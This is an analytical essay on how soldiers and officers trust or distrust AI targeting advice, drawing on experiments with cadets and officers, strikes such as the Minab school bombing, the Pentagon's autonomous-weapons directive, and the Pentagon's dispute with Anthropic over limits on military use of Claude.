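In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited by a course director at the United States Military Academy at West Point took part in an experiment. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds, in which some of these features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the survey described it as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

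Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| … from an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| … from an adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
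| … from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| … from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |

(The paper's summary statistics put the overall shares higher, at 14% and 23%, but the cadets still changed their answers much less often.)

The cadets followed a well-tested adviser almost twice as often as one still undergoing testing, but whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to them. Neither factor influenced the civilians. The cadets' behavior is close to calibrated trust, since the amount of testing is a better basis for believing an adviser than whether it is a machine.

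Kahn and colleagues also counted mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4% of rounds and the civilians in 45.1%.

These percentages are easy to misread because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 the paper reports. About half of these would have had wrong advice, so the cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in roughly 8% of the rounds with wrong advice, and the civilians in roughly 18%. The paper's regression, which uses only those rounds,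 gives 8.3% and 18.2%.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. The experiment counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it, so a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and then heard the AI agree was probably counted as rejecting right advice. If the advice was right in only half the rounds, aversion in 44% of all rounds would mean that participants rejected right advice nearly 90% of the time, which is hard to believe as a measure of distrust. The experiment is good evidence that cadets resist bad advice better than civilians do, but weak evidence of how often they reject good advice.

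Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes work with AI, explains the cadets' advantage, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the civilians could barely do the task themselves, so they had good reason to take advice. They got 52% right in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would have got 50%. However, practice scores did not predict automation bias in the regression, which counts against this explanation. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part, and in 2022 most people had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

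The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting, but also more likely to find it dangerous. On balance, the civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets disagreed.

### What senior officers want from military AI

Cadets are years away from deciding whether an army should adopt a system, but the United States draws its generals and admirals from the officers at its Army and Naval War Colleges. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed these officers in October 2023. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes the survey, which asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which many features of the technology vary at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each separately. Every officer rated nine versions of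 the technology from "strong distrust" to "strong trust", and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
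| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| The most civilian deaths instead of the fewest (0–2) | −0.31 |

An effect of 0.11 is a little under half a point on the original five-point scale, so no single technical feature turned distrust into trust. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. But officers also trusted a system less when people operated it entirely by hand than when it shared control with them, so more human control did not always increase trust.

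The effect of regulation suggests that officers don't see outside limits on military AI as an obstacle. Whether the regulation is international may matter little, since average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Officers also trusted the technology about equally whichever other countries had it, whereas ordinary Americans became more favourable to autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were developing them.

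Lushenko presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The scenario doesn't quite fit, since it concerned a technology an army uses in an ongoing war. The officers were also probably rating more than trust. Few would give a high score to a system that kills a thousand civilians, even if it is reliable and its designers predicted exactly that result.

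Their ratings also don't show what they would do with such a system. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI is a big part of the future. Another wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system that left no human to hold accountable. In a campaign with 10,000 targets, that standard would allow almost 500 mistakes.

### A replica targeting system and a simulated gun

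*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel considered possible strikes. Their intelligence came either from human analysts or from an AI system that the researchers had built as a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. The abstract, reproduced on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

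The second experiment gave participants more of the information behind each recommendation, which narrowed the gap between the AI and the human analysts. But Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information eliminated the gap. He adds that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

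This is the largest experiment of its kind on soldiers, and it took place in a country whose forces have used such systems in war. It undermines the common assumption that people defer to a computer because it seems objective. But it shows only that soldiers were warier of the machine than of human analysts, not that they examined its advice. For example, officers who approved 90% of the strikes that analysts recommended and 80% of those that a machine recommended would be warier of the machine, but they might still be approving most strikes from either source without checking them.

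Explanations that make soldiers more willing to approve a machine's recommendations may not improve their decisions. They help if soldiers approve more of the sound strikes and no more of the unsound ones. But an explanation can also persuade people of something false, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

Some soldiers seem to ignore machines altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 Australian Defence Force trainee officers in charge of a simulated gun in August and September 2024. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly troops carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. The trainees could shoot only after positively identifying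 hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference to the trainees' decisions, though the trainees had a lot of room to improve. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the researchers used a standard logistic model, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle but only 29% with the camera, which means they would have shot roughly seven in ten of the people holding cameras.

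Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them all. The trainees could also see the stranger, and people tend to trust their own eyes over a source they don't know. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of the labels. Still, the result gives both optimists and pessimists about military AI reason to question their assumption that soldiers will pay attention to it.

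### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Two disasters that predate the current generation of AI show both kinds of mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias.

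The crew rejected a correct reading, but probably not because it came from a machine. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and someone had already called the aircraft a fighter. People who expect an attack can misread a correct display. More trust in the computer would not have helped a crew who thought its display confirmed their view.

Patriot crews trusted their software too much in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. A Pentagon review later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

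These crews followed wrong advice, but it is less clear that they had the time and information to notice the errors, which they would have needed for this to count as automation bias. Their trust also reflected Army policy as much as their own state of mind. Advice to trust the computer more would have been good on the *Vincennes* but terrible in a Patriot battery, so armies can't fix such errors by telling everyone to trust machines more or less.

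### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

The best-known report of soldiers deferring to a machine is Yuval Abraham's article in *+972 Magazine*, published on 3 April 2024. He interviewed Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers did not have to examine why it had chosen someone after the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them right. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

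If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Officers were in the loop, but their check was poorly suited to catching the machine's most likely mistakes. Confirming that a target is male can reveal only that the machine has marked a woman, or that a man's phone has passed to one. It can't catch a policeman or a relative whose behaviour resembles a militant's.

Other writers dispute this account. Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that reports that operators had only seconds were "likely incorrect", and cite a later *Washington Post* investigation. They argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, says that Israeli procedures include safeguards and encourage critical use of such systems. The Israeli legal expert Tal Mimran, who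 has taken part in deliberations about targets, told SIGNAL Media that commanders may disregard recommendations from Gospel, a related system. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025), however, uses the Israeli case to challenge the idea that these systems assist human decisions without influencing them.

The defenders may be right about the rules, but a commander's freedom to disregard a recommendation doesn't show how often anyone did so. Their point about confidence levels is also weaker than it first seems. If a commander decides that everyone above a certain score is a target, and nobody then examines each person properly, the commander has formally handed the individual choices to the software. The commander would then be responsible instead of the officer with 20 seconds, but the people on the list would be no better off.

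Records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would do much to settle the dispute. If one name in ten was wrong and officers rejected one in a hundred, they approved most of the wrong names, however good the written procedures were. Without such records, the public has only the accounts of a few anonymous officers and general descriptions of procedure. The officers' accounts are more specific, and they had little to gain by describing their own carelessness, but their accounts do not show how common 20-second approvals were.

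### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine satellite images and other intelligence and to recommend targets. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Cutting staff that far also removes most of the people who might have noticed that something about a target was wrong.

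The United States relied on Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Commanders received information in minutes instead of the hours or days it had once taken.

On the first day of that war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two by 2016, Air Force Times reported. The school also had its own website. A few minutes of research could probably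 have shown that the building was a school.

The first accounts of the Iran school strike blamed people and old data. Futurism, citing a *New York Times* report of 11 March, wrote that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied, and that officials called the strike "human error". A source told The Washington Post (2026) that there had been "some confusion on why it was on the target list". A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead of AI.

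However, investigators had already examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, The New York Times (2026) reported. It said that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school and that its target databases had serious flaws.

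In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, relays that the review named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The newsletter's headline overstates this finding by blaming only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision.

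Several news organisations have reported from their own sources that American forces hit the school because of outdated information, so the evidence for that is strong. The evidence about AI is weaker because it comes from anonymous officials describing a document the public can't read. The investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, KEYT reported in July, but the military then wanted to examine failures that went back years. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). That delay makes it harder for anyone outside the Pentagon to judge how far officers should trust Maven.

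"Human error" and "overreliance on AI" can both describe what happened. Someone failed to correct a database, the software may have passed the old entry on as a target, and an officer approved it. If Bloomberg is right that Maven recommended the school, this was automation bias in the ordinary sense, because the advice was wrong and people could have noticed. Petraeus may also be right that a human made the final decision, but that isn't reassuring if the human had no practical way to discover the mistake.

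Outdated data has also led to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had picked out the wrong building and their databases did not show the embassy's new location. An intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. A system like Maven speeds up targeting. When thousands of targets pass through a headquarters in a short time, more outdated entries reach the people who approve strikes, who have less time to find them.

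Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More AI could help despite the earlier overreliance on it, because a program that compares every target with public maps could well have flagged the school. But such a check would add almost nothing if it used the same outdated database.

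The strike also shaped the debate in Washington. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Oliverio reported that witnesses at the hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make.

Minab is one case, and people investigated it because it went wrong. A fair judgment of Maven would compare civilian harm with and without it across many strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) attempted a similar comparison for early American uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the technology arrived, but the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the software may not have caused the increase.

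### When every target is lawful

Machine advice can change a war even if soldiers judge it well. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on military targets but don't require them. Armies have often held back, out of mercy or prudence or because they couldn't find or strike every lawful target. He contrasts a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, which is more than 18,000 a year. An army that attacks them all may cause enormous destruction without breaking any rule.

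An officer who checks each of those targets perfectly would not prevent this, because each is lawful. Somebody also has to ask whether to attack at all. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how British practice separates these questions: a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may still turn an ally against the war or lead local people to stop helping the army. If software speeds up the legal review and nobody has time for the policy review, neither a person nor a machine considers whether the strike is wise.

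Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany suggest setting stricter limits on civilian harm when software has helped to choose the target, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that their argument is theoretical, and that armies in a bitter urban war might cause just as much destruction without AI. "High-value" would also be hard to define, and commanders under pressure would have reason to define it broadly.

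### Why soldiers seem warier in experiments than in war

Time pressure alone can't explain why soldiers treat machine advice differently in war than in experiments. The West Point cadets had at most ten seconds to look at each aircraft and still resisted most of the wrong advice. But they did this only ten times, in a survey that took about 12 minutes. An officer at war may review targets for 12 hours a day over several weeks, and careful attention is much harder to keep up for that long.

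Soldiers in some experiments could also compare the machine's advice with other evidence. Cadets saw the aircraft, and the Australian trainees saw the stranger's hands. An officer reviewing a list of names may see only a file assembled by software, with no independent evidence that the person is harmless. Even an officer who doesn't trust the machine at all would then have no particular reason to reject this name rather than the next one.

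Experience with a good system can also teach people to stop checking. An officer whose system is right nine times in ten finds that checking usually changes nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that concluded people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, better software could leave officers less able to catch its remaining mistakes, and the cadets' short experiment, in which the advice was wrong about half the time, would underestimate the problem.

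Participants in these experiments also had no superior demanding more targets, and they faced no consequences for rejecting advice. In war, officers who reject too many targets may have to explain the delay, while those who approve a bad target can cite the system and the procedure in their defence. Officers in that position can rely on the machine without trusting it. Kahn and colleagues argue that when commanders write procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those commanders and not with the operators' psychology. Training individual officers to be sceptical would do little to solve that problem.

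People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching. A reader of Schneier's blog raised this doubt about the Israeli experiments, noting that the paper mentions the reported 20-second approvals. Israeli soldiers who had followed the controversy over Lavender would have known which answers looked responsible. Comparing different groups, as the researchers did, only reduces this problem, because a soldier who sees AI advice may still guess what the study is about.

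Wartime reports describe real decisions, but not a representative sample of them. Officers who are troubled by what they did have more reason to speak to a journalist than officers who rejected bad targets. Accident inquiries examine only cases in which nobody stopped the mistake in time. Neither source can show what share of a machine's errors soldiers catch. Experiments can measure this, but so far only with soldiers who know that no one will die.

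An army could measure how often officers approve wrong targets by testing them during real work. Some airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of imaginary weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then telling the screener afterwards. An army could insert targets it knows are wrong into an officer's queue, block any attack on them, and count how many the officer approves. Officers would know that some targets were tests but not which ones, so they might become more careful with all of them. Commanders could then give officers more time for each target until they caught most of the errors, or find out that no realistic amount of time was enough.

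## What governments and companies say about human control

The public has no figures on how many of a machine's mistakes officers catch, so it has to rely on what governments and companies say. Much of this is strategic communication, meaning statements and actions by which a government, military or company tries to shape what audiences believe and accept. True statements can serve this purpose too. But if nothing would make a statement false, the public can't learn anything about the weapon from it.

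### Four common messages

| Message | What would make it false | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human is always in the loop | One attack that no person approved | How long the person had, what they could see and how often they refused |
| The system is more precise than people | People making fewer mistakes with the same targets | Who chose the targets, and how many more strikes there will be |
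| We follow principles of responsible AI | A breach of a principle, if it is specific enough to breach | Who decides that there was a breach, and what happens next |
| Rivals will automate if we do not | A rival that holds back when we do | Which tasks they will automate, and whether our automation encourages theirs |

The first message is the easiest to disprove. A navy that sets its missile defences to fire automatically cannot truthfully say that a human is always in the loop. But the message can be true even when humans decide very little. Israeli officers, for example, described approving Lavender's targets after 20 seconds each. A general who said "our officers had a median of six minutes per target last year and rejected 8% of them" would tell the public much more, and would be much easier to catch in a lie.

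"Precise" can mean that a missile lands close to where someone aimed it, or that a strike hits the right target. A missile can land exactly where it was aimed and still hit the wrong building, so its precision is no evidence about the software or the officer that picked the building. A true claim about a lower error rate can also mislead if the number of strikes changes. Suppose officers working alone make 1,000 strikes and choose the wrong target in 5% of them, which is 50 mistakes. With software, they choose the wrong target in only 3% of strikes but make 4,000 strikes, which is 120 mistakes. The manufacturer can advertise a 40% lower error rate even though the number of wrong strikes has more than doubled.

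The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles vary widely in how much they require. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which a tester can check by trying it. "Equitable" means taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", so the department complies by taking steps, even if the bias remains. "Responsible" and "traceable" depend on staff having "appropriate" judgment and understanding.

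The message about rivals combines a forecast with a recommendation, and the forecast can be right without supporting the recommendation. China automating its missile defences, for example, would not by itself justify letting American software choose which people to attack. The forecast is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what a rival would have done if the other side had held back, yet each side can cite the other's programme as proof.

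### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a human to approve each attack, although people often read it that way.

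The rule concerns design, so a weapon can comply if it allows a commander to exercise judgment, even if the commander does not. The armed services must, however, certify that they have trained operators to exercise such judgment. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "fielding" but not "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying the phrase when it revised the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. An official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme.

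The directive uses a flexible phrase and leaves the officials who review each weapon to decide what it requires. There is a decent argument for this flexibility. A crew defending a ship against missiles may have no time to judge each shot, while an officer planning to bomb a house needs minutes and separate intelligence, so any single standard would be impossible for the crew or far too lax for the officer. That is a reason to set different standards for different weapons, but the directive sets none.

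That review is a real constraint. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area was new that year and rules out weapons that could roam without bounds. He also considers it important that a weapon now needs fresh approval if someone substantially changes its algorithms, targets or surroundings.

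The directive still permits a good deal:

- An autonomous weapon may select and attack people without further human action, if the reviewers approve it.
- A weapon that an operator supervises needs no senior review if it only fires at equipment, such as missiles or drones, to defend a base or vehicle. Scharre notes that the 2023 version no longer requires people to be near such a weapon, so the Navy could put one on a ship without a crew.
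- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".
- The CIA, police and border agencies are outside the directive altogether, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic observes.

Scharre also noted that the standard of proof has softened. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, and now they have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording more accurately reflects what tests can show, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

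The directive's definitions matter more than the famous phrase in determining whether decisions pass to software in practice. The directive defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. Software may find the targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the selection. Such weapons don't need the senior review, and the operator's choice has no minimum time, so an officer who glances at a name for 20 seconds has still selected a target under this definition. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, and that exclusion probably covers much of the targeting software that headquarters use.

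In late 2026 the phrase was department policy rather than law, so officials could change it without a vote in Congress. The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write it into law and add that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The Arms Control Association describes this as an attempt to spell out a principle that "has lacked a clear definition". Campaigners were still pressing for such rules in October, when the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The text that the committee released on 8 December still needed final passage and the president's signature. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and that the Pentagon should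 update its definitions.

Meanwhile, President Trump directed the military in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A 30 November memo set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officials in charge wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

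The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly, delivering "persistent combat power" and "winning the cost exchange". It doesn't mention human judgment in that description. The omission doesn't by itself suggest bad intent, because the directive would apply to the new command anyway. But the command's staff will think about the deadline every week, and may think about appropriate judgment mainly when a weapon is reviewed.

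### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the wording, but it refused on 26 February. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

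The Pentagon's position was that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use its tools within the law. The democratic case for this is strong, because voters can remove a president and Congress can summon a general, but neither can do much about a company's chief executive whose terms of service prohibit a lawful operation.

SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued on a podcast for giving some weapons more autonomy. He said the dispute with Anthropic grew partly out of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put weapons in space. Michael imagined a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States only 90 seconds to respond, and said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. He argued that letting a machine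 respond would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space and the target would be a weapon already on its way. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep. And he wanted to give swarms of armed drones more autonomy because rivals such as China could do the same.

Michael said Anthropic offered one exception for the missile and another for the drone swarm. He rejected granting exceptions case by case because he couldn't predict every use of AI for the next 20 years. He said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" who wouldn't "wig out in the middle".

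Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said that it had never objected to a particular operation. It had different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, Amodei argued that the best current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that it had not accepted. He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so requiring that use be lawful would not protect people. Michael described the same restriction as stopping the military from collecting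 public information in bulk.

Michael's examples are good arguments for automation, but they don't explain why the talks failed, since he says Anthropic was willing to allow those uses. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. The two sides disagreed about uses that nobody had thought of yet, and about who would decide whether to allow them. The examples are also weak arguments for needing Claude in particular. Patriot batteries fired at missiles automatically long before chatbots existed, and the laser that guards sleeping soldiers would probably not need a senior review under the Pentagon's directive.

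A 90-second limit may justify automating a decision that must be made in that time, but it does not justify automating a list of targets that officers will work through over several weeks. Automation in space also carries risk. If a shield mistook a satellite launch for an attack and destroyed the rocket, it could start the crisis its builders meant to prevent.

Amodei's argument also has a gap. He gave no error rate at which his answer would change, so the Pentagon couldn't know what would satisfy him. A company that sets the standard, tests its own product and announces the result is asking for a lot of trust, even when that result hurts its sales. The Pentagon could reasonably have wanted to run the tests itself.

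Each side was asking the other to accept a vulnerability. Anthropic would have had to trust officials to obey the law and to recognise what its models couldn't do. American policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so "any lawful use" might cover more next year than it does now. The Pentagon would have had to trust that Anthropic's restrictions would never interfere with an operation. Both worries were reasonable, and a contract could have eased them, for example by guaranteeing that the service would continue during an operation and by letting an independent inspector see how the military used the models.

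Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that the use of Claude posed a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's supply-chain rule is meant to keep foreign adversaries out of national security systems. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the results so far conflict.

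On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation against a critic. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reports that Lin thought the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but found its broader measures "illegal and baseless". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, and thought this was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

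On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until then,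 the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain.

Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons, but each side's conduct is some evidence of whether it meant what it said. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company is less likely to accept such losses for an objection it doesn't believe, so Anthropic was probably sincere, although its refusal may also have won it admirers among customers and engineers. It could still be wrong about reliability. Lin's observation counts against the Pentagon's sincerity about sabotage, but it doesn't address the more ordinary worry that a supplier might become uncooperative at a bad moment.

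The dispute probably did little to keep decisions with humans. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so one company's refusal mostly changed the supplier. More importantly, both sides were arguing about formally transferring decisions to software. Anthropic's two limits allowed Claude to support human decisions, as it already did in classified systems that the military used in the Iran war. An officer who approved a target at a glance because the software had pointed to it would not have broken the contract or the directive.

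### What different descriptions do to support

Michael's examples involved sleeping soldiers and a Chinese missile, and experiments suggest that such examples can win support for autonomous weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office that worked on the 2023 directive, tested whether Americans' opposition to these weapons depends on the circumstances. People were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel found a similar effect of foreign competition in 2025.

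This is more than spin, because someone who learns that a weapon would save soldiers' lives has a sensible reason to support it. But citizens can rarely check either claim, and each leaves out the other people at risk. A drone that replaces a patrol protects the soldiers who would have walked down the street. It does not necessarily protect the people who live there, and a respondent who hears only about the soldiers may not think to ask whether it does.

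There is less direct evidence on whether it helps to describe a system as an adviser rather than a decider. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Americans rated AI that identifies targets for air strikes somewhat higher than AI that destroys enemy units by itself. The senior American officers in Lushenko's survey also trusted a system less when it was fully autonomous than when a human shared control. But these respondents were comparing different machines, and to test the effect of the word "adviser", researchers would have to describe the same machine in two ways.

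For example, everyone in a survey could read about software that picks targets and an officer who has 20 seconds to reject each one. One group would read that the software "advises" the officer, and a second that it "decides unless the officer objects". Any difference in support between these groups would come from the wording. A third group could read the "advises" version and also learn that officers reject one target in 200. If support were much lower in this group than in the first, that would mean the word "advises" had obscured something people cared about.

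Labels seem likely to make some difference, since Allison, Herzog and Sukin found that the type of weapon affects support even when deaths and effectiveness are equal. But information about mistakes probably matters more. In the drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, far more Americans preferred the autonomous drone once they read that it was somewhat less likely to hit civilians. Of the four common messages, "more precise than people" therefore most needs checking.

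What people hear from governments and companies also depends on which news outlet reports it. Defense One's *AI has a political problem* describes a 2023 study that found liberal-leaning American news outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, mostly because of concern that AI would magnify social biases. A general who promises precision may therefore reassure one newspaper's readers without addressing the concerns of another's.

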